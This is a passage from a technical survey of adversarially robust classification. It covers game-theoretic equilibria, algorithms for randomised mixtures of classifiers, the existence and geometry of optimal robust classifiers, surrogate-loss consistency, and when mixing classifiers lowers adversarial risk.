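In general, the theorem guarantees only approximate equilibria, in which the mixture's adversarial risk may be slightly above the value of the game. If the defender has finitely many classifiers, the adversarial risk is a continuous convex function of the mixing probabilities, which form a compact set, so an exact equilibrium exists, even with the 0-1 loss.

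### Algorithms for a finite list of classifiers

Meunier and colleagues give two algorithms for finding the best probabilities $q_1,\dots,q_L$ for a list of $L$ classifiers that are already trained. The first, the oracle algorithm, starts with equal probabilities and repeats three steps:

- find the strongest attack on the current mixture;
- measure the loss $g_k$ of each classifier on the attacked data;
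- subtract a small multiple of $g_k$ from each $q_k$, and replace the result with the nearest valid list of probabilities.

Classifiers that do badly against the current attack lose probability. By Danskin's theorem, the losses $g_k$ form a subgradient of the adversarial risk. If the losses measured in each round are within $\delta$ of those under a truly optimal attack, the best mixture found in $T$ rounds has an adversarial risk at most

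$$2\delta+\frac{2M\sqrt L}{\sqrt T}$$

above the optimum. With two classifiers, the 0-1 loss and perfect attacks, 3,200 rounds guarantee a result within 0.05.

The algorithm needs an "oracle" that finds the strongest attack, but finding it is NP-hard even for mixtures of linear classifiers. Suppose that $L$ linear classifiers all have a score of zero at the same input, and the attacker wants to push as many scores as possible below zero. The attacker must then find a direction that has a negative inner product with as many weight vectors as possible. This is the same problem as finding the linear classifier with the fewest errors on $L$ labelled points, which is NP-hard.

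Their second algorithm replaces the maximum over the ball with a smooth approximation. For each data point, it draws $m$ random points $u_1,\dots,u_m$ from the ball and minimises the average over the data of

$$\alpha\log\Big(\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m \exp\Big(\frac1\alpha\sum_{k=1}^L q_k\,\ell_k(u_j,y)\Big)\Big),$$

where $\ell_k$ is the loss of classifier $k$. A large $\alpha$ gives nearly the average loss over the sampled points, and a small $\alpha$ gives nearly the maximum. For instance, if the loss is 1 on a tenth of the points and 0 on the others, the expression equals about 0.77 at $\alpha=0.1$ and 0.98 at $\alpha=0.01$. It is smooth and convex in the probabilities, so an accelerated gradient method can minimise it with an error that shrinks like $1/T^2$.

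Attacks are still hard to find in the smooth version. The error bound for random sampling contains the factor $e^{M/\alpha}$, which is about 22,000 for $M=1$ and $\alpha=0.1$. A smaller $\alpha$ approximates the maximum better, but the bound then requires far more samples. If only a tiny part of the ball fools the mixture, random points will probably miss it.

Meunier and colleagues tested both algorithms on artificial data in the plane, with class $-1$ in the middle and a cluster of class $+1$ on each side. The defender could mix ten randomly generated linear classifiers. The oracle algorithm converged, and the smooth version approached the same result as $\alpha$ decreased. For budgets above 2, the best mixture had a strictly lower adversarial risk than the best single classifier. The arrangement of the classes resembles the example with $f_1$ and $f_2$, and a single line cannot separate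 the middle from both sides. The experiment therefore shows that mixing helps a very restricted hypothesis class, but it did not test classifiers that can draw two boundaries.

### Training the networks along with the mixture

With neural networks, the defender has to find good networks to mix as well as choose their probabilities. Meunier and colleagues proposed a heuristic that attacks the current mixture, trains one randomly chosen network on the attacked images, and adjusts the mixing probabilities at regular intervals. With only one network, this is the same as ordinary adversarial training.

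Meunier and colleagues trained mixtures of up to four ResNet-18 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. The mixtures beat a single adversarially trained network by more than one percentage point under strong attacks, with no loss of clean accuracy. A mixture of two took about four times as long to train as one network, and a mixture of four took about twelve times as long. They kept the better of two runs for each setting and warned that the amount of computation required made precise conclusions difficult.

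The epoch at which a mixture of five networks looked most robust depended on the attack. Under PGD with 20 steps, it was epoch 198, near the end of training. Under a stronger attack, the mixture's accuracy fell from 47.6% at epoch 101 to 45.3% at epoch 198.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game*, proposed a method with a convergence proof, called Fully Randomized Adversarial Training (FRAT). It updates all the networks and their probabilities in every round. The attacker's steps resemble PGD with added random noise, so that the attack is a random sample that favours points of high loss. Each network then takes a gradient step on the attacked data, and its probability changes according to

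$$q_j\ \leftarrow\ \frac{q_j\,e^{-\eta L_j}}{\sum_k q_k\,e^{-\eta L_k}},$$

where $L_j$ is the loss of network $j$ on that data and $\eta$ is a step size. In the full version of the method, the attacker responds to the average of all the mixtures so far. This damps the cycles that arise when each player responds only to the other's latest move.

Xie and colleagues prove that an idealised version of FRAT converges to a mixed equilibrium, with a duality gap that shrinks roughly as $1/T$ over time $T$. The proof replaces the separate rounds with continuous time and the handful of networks with a continuous distribution that initially covers the whole parameter space. It also assumes a bounded, smooth loss and a compact parameter space without boundary, which rules out the 0-1 loss and ordinary networks with ReLU units and unbounded weights.

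The size of the gradient steps in the proof is a bigger problem. To obtain the $1/T$ rate, the steps must be so small that the weights move a total distance of only order $1/T$. The idealised method therefore converges by shifting probability towards networks that were good from the start. With millions of weights, no realistic number of networks could cover the parameter space. In practice FRAT uses two to four networks and relies on gradient steps to improve them, so the theorem does not explain its performance.

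Xie and colleagues attacked each method on CIFAR-10 with two versions of APGD. One raises cross-entropy, and the other a loss based on the differences between class scores. The last column gives the accuracy when the attacker may use whichever version works on each image.

| Method | Clean | Cross-entropy | Score differences | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training, 1 network | 80.6 | 49.7 | 48.1 | 47.6 |
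| BAT, 2 networks | 80.6 | 53.3 | 45.2 | 45.0 |
| Heuristic of Meunier and colleagues, 4 networks | 79.2 | 50.4 | 47.7 | 47.3 |
| FRAT, 2 networks | 81.1 | 50.9 | 49.3 | 48.5 |
| FRAT, 4 networks | 81.6 | 52.1 | 50.1 | 49.4 |

BAT did best against the cross-entropy attack, the kind it had used in training, but under both attacks it was less robust than a single network. The heuristic of Meunier and colleagues did not reproduce its earlier gain. With four networks, FRAT improved on ordinary adversarial training by 1.8 points, and by 2.3 points on CIFAR-100. Each training step took more than four times as long on CIFAR-10. Xie and colleagues did not compare the mixture with a single larger network, or with a deterministic classifier that averages the scores of the same four networks, so the gain may come from the extra networks and computation rather than from choosing among the networks at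 random.

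## Existence of an optimal deterministic classifier with two classes

With two classes and every measurable classifier allowed, the transport formula gives the infimum of the adversarial risk over deterministic classifiers. If a classifier attains this infimum, it forms a pure equilibrium with an optimal attack. Proving that such a classifier exists takes more care than in ordinary classification, partly because the adversarial risk of a classifier is not always defined.

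### Regions without a probability

A two-class classifier amounts to a region $A$ of inputs where it answers $+1$. Let $A^\varepsilon$ be the union of the closed balls of radius $\varepsilon$ around the points of $A$, and let $A^c$ be the rest of the input space. With $P_+$ and $P_-$ for the parts of the data with label $+1$ and $-1$, the adversarial risk is

$$R_\varepsilon(A)=P_-(A^\varepsilon)+P_+\big((A^c)^\varepsilon\big).$$

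Probability theory normally assigns probabilities to Borel sets, the sets built from balls by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions. Pydi and Jog show that $A^\varepsilon$ can fail to be a Borel set even when $A$ is one.

Their example uses the fact that a Borel set in the plane can have a non-Borel projection onto a line. Take a Borel set $S\subset[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]^2$ whose projection onto the first coordinate axis is not Borel, and map the square onto a half-cylinder of radius $\varepsilon$ by sending $(x_1,x_2)$ to $(x_1,\,x_2,\sqrt{\varepsilon^2-x_2^2})$. Each point of the half-cylinder lies exactly $\varepsilon$ from the point of the axis with the same first coordinate, and farther than $\varepsilon$ from every other point of the axis. The closed balls of radius $\varepsilon$ around the image of $S$ therefore meet the axis in exactly the projection of $S$. The union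 of these balls is not Borel, because if it were, the projection would be Borel too.

There are three common repairs:

- One can assign probabilities to more sets. The expansion $A^\varepsilon$ of a Borel set is always the continuous image of a Borel set, and every probability distribution extends to such images in only one way. Frank and Niles-Weed (2022), in *The Consistency of Adversarial Training for Binary Classification*, work with "universally measurable" functions, a class that contains the worst-case version of each of its members.
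- One can replace $A^\varepsilon$ by the set of points whose distance from $A$ is at most $\varepsilon$. This set is closed and therefore Borel, but it may count too many errors. If $A$ is the interval from 0 to 1 without its endpoints, the point $-\varepsilon$ is at distance $\varepsilon$ from $A$, yet the attacker cannot quite move it into $A$.
- One can require every move to be strictly shorter than $\varepsilon$, which makes all expansions open sets. Morris and Murray (2024), in *Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, choose this version because it is simpler. Its drawback is that an open ball of radius zero is empty, so the formula no longer gives the ordinary error rate at $\varepsilon=0$.

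The versions differ only at points exactly $\varepsilon$ away from $A$ or $A^c$. These points have zero volume in $\mathbb{R}^d$, because a fixed share of every small ball around each of them lies closer than $\varepsilon$ to $A$ or $A^c$, respectively, whereas a set with positive volume fills nearly all of the small balls around some of its points. If the data have a density, the choice of version therefore does not affect the risk.

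Trained networks cause no difficulty either, since a continuous score produces regions that are open or closed. But an existence proof requires building new regions from infinitely many old ones, and the new regions can be far less regular. According to Pydi and Jog, some earlier theoretical work contains incorrect proofs because it neglected this issue.

### An optimal classifier from nearly optimal ones

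Without an attacker, the best classifier picks the more common label at each input separately. Under attack, the label chosen at one input affects all data within $\varepsilon$ of it, so the best label there depends on the labels nearby. In *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2021) give sufficient conditions for an optimal classifier to exist when the attacker can move inputs within a ball. They stress that one cannot construct it point by point. The proofs are delicate. Laurent Meunier found a missing step in an earlier version, and Ryan Murray found an error.

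A short existence proof is possible using unions and intersections. Let $v(A)=P_-(A^\varepsilon)$, the largest amount of class $-1$ that the attacker can bring into $A$. For any two regions,

$$v(A\cup B)+v(A\cap B)\ \le\ v(A)+v(B),$$

because $(A\cup B)^\varepsilon$ is the union of $A^\varepsilon$ and $B^\varepsilon$, while $(A\cap B)^\varepsilon$ lies inside their intersection. The inequality can be strict. If all the mass sits at 0 and the budget is 1, the attacker can bring it to $-1$ or to $+1$ but not to both, so with $A=\{-1\}$ and $B=\{1\}$ the left side is 1 and the right side is 2.

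The same inequality holds for $P_+$ and the complements, and adding the two gives

$$R_\varepsilon(A\cup B)+R_\varepsilon(A\cap B)\ \le\ R_\varepsilon(A)+R_\varepsilon(B).$$

Let $m$ be the greatest lower bound on the adversarial risk, and suppose the risks of $A$ and $B$ exceed $m$ by $a$ and $b$. Since $A\cap B$ has risk at least $m$, the risk of $A\cup B$ exceeds $m$ by at most $a+b$. Now take regions $A_1,A_2,\dots$ such that the risk of $A_k$ exceeds $m$ by at most $2^{-k}$. The risk of the union of $A_n,A_{n+1},\dots$ then exceeds $m$ by at most $2^{-n}+2^{-n-1}+\dots=2^{1-n}$, and the intersection of all these unions has risk exactly $m$. The infinite steps are valid because the expansion of a union is the union of the expansions, and the expansion of an intersection is no larger than the intersection of the expansions. The classifier that answers $+1$ exactly at the points in infinitely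 many of the $A_k$ is therefore optimal.

Sion's theorem, like Fan's, uses averages of strategies. The average of two regions is not a region, so neither theorem applies here. With more than two classes, existence needs a different proof.

### The hardest pair of distributions

An equilibrium also requires an optimal attack. Pydi and Jog noticed that $v$ is a 2-alternating capacity, a set function that satisfies the inequality above, never decreases when a set grows, and behaves well under certain limits. Peter Huber and Volker Strassen had studied such functions in 1973 in the theory of robust hypothesis testing, where each of two hypotheses is a set of distributions. They proved that if 2-alternating capacities describe both sets, then some pair of distributions, one from each set, is the hardest to tell apart. Some best test for this pair is also the best worst-case test for the two sets.

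In adversarial classification, the two sets contain the distributions that the attacker can produce from each class. Pydi and Jog conclude that for any two classes in $\mathbb{R}^d$, equally common or not,

$$\min_{A}\ \max_{Q\in\mathcal{A}_\varepsilon(P)}R(A,Q)\;=\;\max_{Q\in\mathcal{A}_\varepsilon(P)}\ \min_{A}\,R(A,Q),$$

and that both players have optimal choices. The inner minimum on the right is the Bayes error of $Q$, the lowest error rate possible for someone who knows $Q$. The value of the game is therefore the largest Bayes error that the attacker can force, and the game has a pure equilibrium. Pydi and Jog contrast this with the result of Pinot and colleagues, whose attacker pays a penalty for moving points.

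Huber and Strassen's pair is also the hardest for every ratio of class sizes. In the earlier example with six points on a line, class $+1$ sits at 0, 1 and 4, class $-1$ sits at 2, 5 and 6, and the budget is 1. One optimal attack for equally common classes moves the points at 1 and 2 to 1.5 and those at 4 and 5 to 4.5. If class $+1$ has probability 0.4, that attack forces an error of only 0.27, although the value of the game is still 1/3. Moving the points at 0, 1 and 2 to 1 and those at 4, 5 and 6 to 5 forces an error of 1/3 in both cases and is optimal for every other ratio of class sizes.

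In the more general spaces with midpoints, Pydi and Jog use the transport formula instead of capacities. They obtain only an approximate equilibrium there because they do not prove that an optimal classifier exists. The argument with unions and intersections proves this, since it uses no Euclidean geometry. Pydi and Jog also prove that an optimal attack exists when the two classes are equally common, so in that case the equilibrium is exact.

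### A penalty on the boundary

An input counts as an error under attack either because the classifier already gets it wrong or because it lies too close to the decision boundary. Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, turn this observation into a formula,

$$R_\varepsilon(A)=R_0(A)+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{Per}_\varepsilon(A),\qquad \mathrm{Per}_\varepsilon(A)=\frac{P_-(A^\varepsilon\setminus A)+P_+\big((A^c)^\varepsilon\setminus A^c\big)}{\varepsilon}.$$

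The numerator is the amount of correctly labelled data within $\varepsilon$ of the boundary, on either side. Dividing it by the width of the strip gives a kind of perimeter that counts more where data are dense. Minimising adversarial risk is therefore ordinary classification with a penalty on this perimeter, similar to the penalties that keep outlines smooth in image processing.

The penalty removes fine detail. Suppose we keep only the part of the $+1$ region $A$ that balls of radius $\varepsilon$ can cover without leaving $A$, and assign the rest to class $-1$. The $+1$ inputs that were safe from attack are the centres of such balls, so they stay safe, and shrinking the $+1$ region makes no $-1$ input easier to attack. The adversarial risk therefore does not rise. So there is always an optimal classifier whose $+1$ region is a union of balls of radius $\varepsilon$, with no thinner spikes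 or islands, and another whose $-1$ region is such a union. Bungert and colleagues show by example that in two or more dimensions there may be no single optimal classifier with both properties.

For small budgets, the penalty also breaks ties between classifiers that are equally good on clean data. Suppose that all inputs on the left of a line have label $-1$, all those on the right have label $+1$, and both labels are equally likely throughout a stretch in the middle. Any pattern of answers in the middle gives the same ordinary error rate. But a boundary at a point $y$ in the middle adds about $\varepsilon$ times the density of the data at $y$ to the robust error, so the best robust classifier has a single boundary where inputs are rarest. More generally, Bungert and Stinson (2022) prove in *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning* that, under mild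 conditions on the data, the limits of optimal robust classifiers as the budget goes to zero are the ordinary Bayes classifiers with the smallest weighted perimeter.

### Boundaries that shift and regions that vanish

For larger budgets, one can follow the boundary exactly in one dimension. In an example from Frank (2024), in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, inputs lie between $-1$ and $1$, and the two labels have densities

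$$p_+(x)=\tfrac13(1-x),\qquad p_-(x)=\tfrac16(1+x).$$

Two thirds of the data have label $+1$. The densities cross at $1/3$, so the ordinary Bayes classifier outputs $+1$ to the left of $1/3$ and $-1$ to the right.

With a boundary at $b$, the attacker can cause errors on class $+1$ to the right of $b-\varepsilon$ and on class $-1$ to the left of $b+\varepsilon$. Moving the boundary slightly to the right rescues $+1$ inputs near $b-\varepsilon$ and exposes $-1$ inputs near $b+\varepsilon$. At the best boundary these effects cancel:

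$$p_+(b-\varepsilon)=p_-(b+\varepsilon),\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad b=\frac{1+\varepsilon}{3}.$$

The adversarial risk at this boundary is $\frac29(1+\varepsilon)^2$. A classifier that always outputs $+1$ has a risk of $1/3$ at every budget, so it has the lower risk once $\varepsilon$ exceeds $\sqrt{3/2}-1\approx0.225$.

| Budget | Best boundary | Lowest adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 22.2% |
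| 0.1 | 0.367 | 26.9% |
| 0.2 | 0.400 | 32.0% |
| 0.3 | none | 33.3% |

The boundary moves slowly and then disappears. Just before it disappears, the classifier still outputs $-1$ on an interval of length 0.59, more than a quarter of the range.

In another of Frank's examples, the region where the classifier answers $-1$ shrinks as the budget $\varepsilon$ grows, until it no longer helps. Class $-1$ has density $1/5$ between $-1/4$ and $1/4$, and class $+1$ has density $3/5$ on the rest of the interval from $-1$ to $1$. For budgets up to $1/8$, an optimal classifier answers $-1$ only between $-\frac14+\varepsilon$ and $\frac14-\varepsilon$. This protects all of class $+1$, but the attacker can cause errors on $4\varepsilon/5$ of the data, all from class $-1$. At $\varepsilon=1/8$ the middle region is exactly $2\varepsilon$ wide, so the attacker can push every input out of it, and the adversarial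 risk is $1/10$, the same as for a classifier that always answers $+1$.

For budgets between $1/8$ and $1/4$, the answers in this middle region no longer affect the adversarial risk, but they still affect the error rate on clean data. At $\varepsilon=1/8$, this error rate is 10% when the classifier answers $+1$ everywhere and 5% when it answers $-1$ in the middle region. A developer with several optimal robust classifiers can therefore choose the one that is most accurate on clean data without increasing the adversarial risk.

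Frank proves that, for data on a line with a density, every optimal classifier is equivalent to one whose regions are all intervals longer than $2\varepsilon$. If the inputs fill an interval and both labels are possible throughout, the number of regions never increases as the budget $\varepsilon$ grows. In many cases the robust boundary stays within $\varepsilon$ of the ordinary one, such as when the inputs are evenly spread over an interval and the label probabilities vary continuously. The earlier example of two normal distributions with the same mean is an exception.

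### When a surrogate loss leads to the right classifier

Training minimises a surrogate loss, so the existence of a classifier with the lowest error rate under attack does not mean that training looks for it. Let $\varphi(yf(x))$ be the loss of a score function $f$ on an input with label $y=\pm1$. The minimax theorem of Frank and Niles-Weed applies if the data have a density and $\varphi$ is non-negative, decreasing and lower semicontinuous and tends to zero for large arguments. It says that

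$$\min_f\ \max_{Q\in\mathcal{A}_\varepsilon(P)}\mathbb{E}_Q\big[\varphi(yf(x))\big]=\max_{Q\in\mathcal{A}_\varepsilon(P)}\ \min_f\ \mathbb{E}_Q\big[\varphi(yf(x))\big],$$

where $f$ ranges over all measurable functions, and that both players have optimal choices. The loss need not be convex, and the optimal attack moves each input to a definite place without randomising.

The scores may be infinite. This removes the difficulty in the earlier example of a single input with label $+1$, where the defender could always lower the cross-entropy by using a larger weight. In that example, an infinite score has zero loss and is optimal.

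If the attacker moves first, the problem splits up point by point. Where a share $\eta$ of the attacked data has label $+1$, the best score has an average loss of

$$C_\varphi(\eta)=\min_s\big[\eta\,\varphi(s)+(1-\eta)\,\varphi(-s)\big].$$

For cross-entropy this is $-\eta\log\eta-(1-\eta)\log(1-\eta)$, the entropy of the label. For the error rate it is the smaller of $\eta$ and $1-\eta$. In both cases the attacker tries to make the labels as uncertain as possible, but the optimal attacks may differ because the two measures of uncertainty differ.

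A surrogate loss is adversarially consistent for some data if every sequence of score functions that drives the surrogate risk under attack to its minimum also drives the adversarial error rate to its minimum. Without an attacker, a convex decreasing loss is consistent for all data exactly when it has a negative slope at zero, and cross-entropy qualifies. With an attacker, it can fail badly. Suppose that both classes have the same normal distribution, so that the lowest error rate is 1/2. Let the score be $1/n$ and $-1/n$ on alternating stripes narrower than $\varepsilon$. The attacker can move any input to a stripe with the wrong sign, so the error rate under attack is 1 for every $n$. But the cross-entropy under attack is $\log(1+e^{1/n})$, which tends to $\log 2$, the lowest possible amount. (The 2022 paper by Frank and Niles-Weed states that ordinary consistency is enough when the data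 have a density, which this example contradicts.)

The trouble comes from scores near zero. Where the two labels are equally likely, a score of zero minimises any convex loss, and tiny fluctuations around zero barely change the loss but do change the predicted label. Frank (2024), in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, explains that a loss is adversarially consistent for all data exactly when $C_\varphi(1/2)<\varphi(0)$, which no convex loss satisfies. The ramp loss, which is 1 for negative arguments, falls linearly to 0 between 0 and 1, and stays at 0 afterwards, does satisfy it. Its value at a score of zero is 1, whereas a confident constant answer has an average loss of 1/2 when the labels are equally likely, so the stripes are far from optimal. However, the ramp loss has zero gradient wherever the network is confidently wrong, which makes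 it harder to train with.

Convex losses are still adversarially consistent for many distributions, and Frank describes which ones. Two optimal classifiers are "equivalent up to degeneracy" if every region that contains their intersection and lies inside their union is also optimal. In the example with the middle region, classifiers that differ only in how they label that region are equivalent for budgets between $1/8$ and $1/4$. The adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy if all optimal classifiers are equivalent. For data with a density, this holds exactly when all optimal classifiers make the same number of errors under attack on class $-1$, and therefore also on class $+1$. Frank proves that, on such data, a convex loss that is consistent without an attacker is adversarially consistent if and only if the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique in this sense.

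In the example with stripes, always answering $+1$ and always answering $-1$ are both optimal, but they sacrifice different classes, so uniqueness fails. Other cases vary:

| Data | Budgets at which a convex loss can fail |
|---|---|
| Two normal distributions, same mean, different variances | none |
| Two normal distributions, same variance, different means | half the distance between the means, and above |
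| The densities $\frac13(1-x)$ and $\frac16(1+x)$ | only $\sqrt{3/2}-1$ |
| Inputs uniform on $[-1,1]$, label $+1$ with probability 1/4 left of 0 and 3/4 right of 0 | every positive budget |

In the last case, the ordinary Bayes classifier is unique, with its boundary at 0. But for budgets $\varepsilon$ up to 1/3, every boundary between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ has the same adversarial risk, $\frac14+\frac34\varepsilon$, because moving the boundary to the right increases the risk from class $+1$ and reduces the risk from class $-1$ by the same amount.

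If some classifier has zero adversarial risk, the usual convex losses are always adversarially consistent. In more than one dimension, deciding whether uniqueness holds for general data is an open problem. Frank observes that uniqueness often fails at only a few budgets when the classes differ in size, so inconsistency may be rare in practice. The theorem also concerns minimisation over all functions, and a network of limited size may miss the best classifier for other reasons.

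### How far robust boundaries lie from ordinary ones

In one dimension, the robust boundary usually moves by an amount comparable to the budget $\varepsilon$. Early results in higher dimensions controlled only the volume on which the robust and ordinary classifiers disagree, which allows a thin spike of the robust region to extend far into the other class. Morris and Murray ruled this out for small budgets by proving convergence in the Hausdorff distance, the largest distance from a point in either region to the other region. Their rate of $\varepsilon^{1/(d+2)}$ in $d$ dimensions is almost uninformative for images. For CIFAR, where $d = 3{,}072$, a budget of $\varepsilon = 0.031$ gives $0.031^{1/3074}$, or about 0.999.

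In October 2026, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, removed the dimension from the exponent. Let $A_0$ be the region where the ordinary Bayes classifier answers $+1$ and $A_\varepsilon$ the corresponding region for any optimal robust classifier. Within any bounded part of the input space, the Hausdorff distance between them is at most

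- a constant times $\sqrt\varepsilon$ if the boundary of $A_0$ may have corners (but no infinitely sharp cusps);
- a constant times $\varepsilon$ if the boundary is smooth.

The theorem assumes that the densities are continuous, that data occur everywhere, and that the difference between the two class densities grows at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary. Without the last condition, the boundary could move a long way with little increase in loss.

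The proof improves a robust classifier by cutting a ball out of it. Suppose that $A_\varepsilon$ sticks out beyond $A_0$ by a distance $D$. Near the tip, class $-1$ is denser than class $+1$ by at least a constant times $D$. Remove a ball of radius $r+\varepsilon$ there. The $-1$ inputs within $r$ of its centre become safe, while $+1$ inputs within $r+2\varepsilon$ may become errors. The larger ball has more volume than the smaller one by a factor of

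$$\Big(\frac{r+2\varepsilon}{r}\Big)^d\approx1+\frac{2\varepsilon d}{r}.$$

The cut therefore lowers the adversarial risk if $D$ exceeds some constant times $\varepsilon d/r$. Since $A_\varepsilon$ is optimal, no cut can lower the risk, so $D$ is at most of order $\varepsilon d/r$. Near a corner, there may be room only for a ball of radius about $D/2$, which gives $D\lesssim\sqrt{d\,\varepsilon}$. Next to a smooth boundary, a ball of fixed size fits, which gives $D\lesssim d\,\varepsilon$. The constants still depend on the dimension, but much more mildly than before.

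Both rates are probably the best possible. Morris and colleagues support this with calculations that replace the adversarial risk by the ordinary risk plus $\varepsilon$ times the length of the boundary. Rounding off a corner at a scale $r$ shortens the boundary by an amount proportional to $r$, which lowers the boundary term by about $\varepsilon r$. It also mislabels an area of order $r^2$ where the class densities differ by about $r$, which raises the ordinary risk by about $r^3$. The total is smallest when $r$ is proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$. A disc has no corners, but shrinking it also shortens its boundary, and the best reduction in radius is proportional to $\varepsilon$.

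These distances imply that robustness need not reduce clean accuracy much when the budget is small. Near a smooth boundary, the two classifiers disagree on a strip whose width is of order $\varepsilon$, where the class densities differ by at most order $\varepsilon$, so the extra error on clean data in a bounded region is of order $\varepsilon^2$. Earlier examples of a severe conflict between robustness and accuracy concerned linear classifiers, and Preetum Nakkiran had suggested that the conflict arises because such classifiers are too simple. The new theorem supports this view for small budgets. With larger budgets, robustness can greatly reduce clean accuracy even for the best possible classifier, as in the earlier example with 100 weak features.

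Morris and colleagues also prove that both rates hold with high probability for classifiers that minimise the adversarial risk on a random sample. The sample must be very large because it has to represent the data well in every small ball. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it needs about $\varepsilon^{-3d/2}$ points for the first rate and slightly more than $\varepsilon^{-2d}$ for the second. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ in three dimensions, that is about 30,000 and 1,000,000 points. Images have far more dimensions, so no image dataset could be large enough.

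## When mixing classifiers lowers the error

For two classes, the theorems seemed to conflict. Pinot and colleagues and Meunier and colleagues gave reasons to randomise, while Pydi and Jog proved that a single deterministic classifier can be optimal. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) resolved the conflict by explaining that the results in favour of a deterministic classifier allow every measurable classifier, whereas in practice the defender chooses from a smaller set, such as linear classifiers or networks of a certain size. Mixing classifiers from that set can lower the error because it produces behaviour that no single member has. But with two classes, some deterministic combination of the same classifiers does at least as well as the mixture.

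### Cutting a mixture at every threshold

Let $h(x)$ be the probability that a randomised classifier answers $+1$ at the input $x$. The classifier may draw one of several networks, or it may add random noise to the input or the weights. For each threshold $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, let $f_\alpha$ be the deterministic classifier that answers $+1$ exactly where $h(x)>\alpha$. Then

$$R_\varepsilon(h)=\int_0^1 R_\varepsilon(f_\alpha)\,d\alpha .$$

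The adversarial risk of the randomised classifier $h$ is therefore the average of the adversarial risks of the classifiers $f_\alpha$, so at least one $f_\alpha$ has a risk no higher than that of $h$.

To prove this, take a data point with label $-1$, and let $s$ be the supremum of $h$ over the ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around it. The attacker can make the randomised classifier err with probability $s$, or as close to $s$ as desired. The attacker can fool $f_\alpha$ exactly when $h$ exceeds $\alpha$ somewhere in the ball, which means when $\alpha<s$. This is true for a share $s$ of all thresholds. If the label is $+1$ and $i$ is the infimum of $h$ over the ball, the attacker can make the randomised classifier err with probability $1-i$. The attacker can fool $f_\alpha$ if $\alpha>i$ and cannot if $\alpha<i$, so the share of thresholds is again $1-i$. The two sides agree at every data point,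 and therefore also on average. (Gnecco Heredia and colleagues state the general result as an inequality, which is enough for the conclusion.)

In the example with the classifiers $f_1$ and $f_2$, half of the data is at 0 with label $-1$, a quarter is at each of $-1$ and $+1$ with label $+1$, and the budget is 1. Choosing between $f_1$ and $f_2$ with a fair coin toss gives $+1$ with probability 1/2 outside the interval from $-1/2$ to $1/2$, and with probability 0 inside it. Thresholding this probability function can produce only two different classifiers.

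| Classifier | Error on clean data | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss between $f_1$ and $f_2$ | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Threshold below 1/2: $+1$ outside the interval | 0 | 1 |
| Threshold of 1/2 or more: always $-1$ | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Each cut applies to half of all thresholds, so the coin toss has an adversarial risk of 3/4, the average of 1 and 1/2. This is lower than the risk of $f_1$ and $f_2$, which is 1 for both, but higher than the risk of the constant answer $-1$, which the defender's class did not contain.

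With $\varepsilon=0$, the same formula averages the error rates on clean data. But the best threshold under attack may do poorly on clean data, and in this example no deterministic classifier matches the coin toss on both adversarial risk and clean error. A deterministic classifier with an adversarial risk below 1 must be safe from attack at one or more of the three points. If it is safe at 0, it answers $-1$ everywhere from $-1$ to $1$ and gets both outer points wrong. If it is safe at an outer point, it answers $+1$ at 0, which is wrong. Either way, it is wrong on at least half of the clean data. So a defender who wants a particular balance between the two error rates can have a reason to randomise even with two classes.

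For a mixture of $M$ classifiers, $f_\alpha$ is a weighted vote that outputs $+1$ if the members that output $+1$ have a total probability above $\alpha$. With equal probabilities there are only $M$ such rules, which require at least one vote for $+1$, at least two, and so on. With unequal probabilities there can be up to $2^M$. For a classifier that adds noise to its input, $f_\alpha$ outputs $+1$ if the noisy classifier does so with probability above $\alpha$. With $\alpha=1/2$ this is randomised smoothing, a well-known defence that takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the input.

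A vote has to run every member on every input, whereas a mixture runs only the one it draws.

### The matching penny gap

A defender choosing between a mixture and its individual classifiers needs a different comparison. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues base it on matching pennies, a game in which two players each show one side of a coin and one of them wins if the sides match. An attacker faces a similar problem when each of two classifiers can be fooled by a perturbation within the budget, but no single perturbation fools both. The attacker then has to guess which classifier the defender will draw.

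Suppose the defender draws $f$ from a distribution $\mu$. The matching penny gap at a data point $(x,y)$ is

$$\pi_\mu(x,y)=\Pr_{f\sim\mu}\big[f(x')\ne y\text{ for some }x'\text{ in the ball}\big]-\sup_{x'}\Pr_{f\sim\mu}\big[f(x')\ne y\big],$$

where the supremum is over the ball around $x$. The first term is the expected loss if the attacker could see the draw before moving the point, and the second is the expected loss if the attacker must move first. Averaging over the data gives

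$$R_\varepsilon(\mu)=\mathbb{E}_{f\sim\mu}\big[R_\varepsilon(f)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\pi_\mu(x,y)\big].$$

The mixture therefore has lower risk than the best classifier in the class exactly when the expected gap exceeds the difference between the members' average risk and the lowest risk in the class. This is true for any number of labels.

In the example, the attacker can fool $f_1$ at the point 0 by moving it left and $f_2$ by moving it right, so the gap at 0 is $1-\frac12=\frac12$. Moving an outer point to 0 fools both classifiers at once, so the gap at the outer points is zero. Half of the data is at 0, so the expected gap is 1/4, and the coin toss has a risk of $1-\frac14=\frac34$.

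Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also give an example in the plane where a mixture beats every linear classifier. Half of the data sits at $(0,1)$ with label $+1$. A sixth sits at each of $(-2.7,\,1.1)$, $(2.7,\,1.1)$ and $(0,-2)$ with label $-1$, and the attacker may move any point by a Euclidean distance of up to 1. A linear classifier that is safe from attack at the $+1$ point can be safe at only one of the other three, so the lowest risk is 1/3. Two mirror-image linear classifiers achieve this risk. Both are vulnerable at $(0,-2)$, but no single move of that point fools both, so choosing between them with a fair coin toss lowers the risk by $\frac16\cdot\frac12$, from 1/3 to 1/4.

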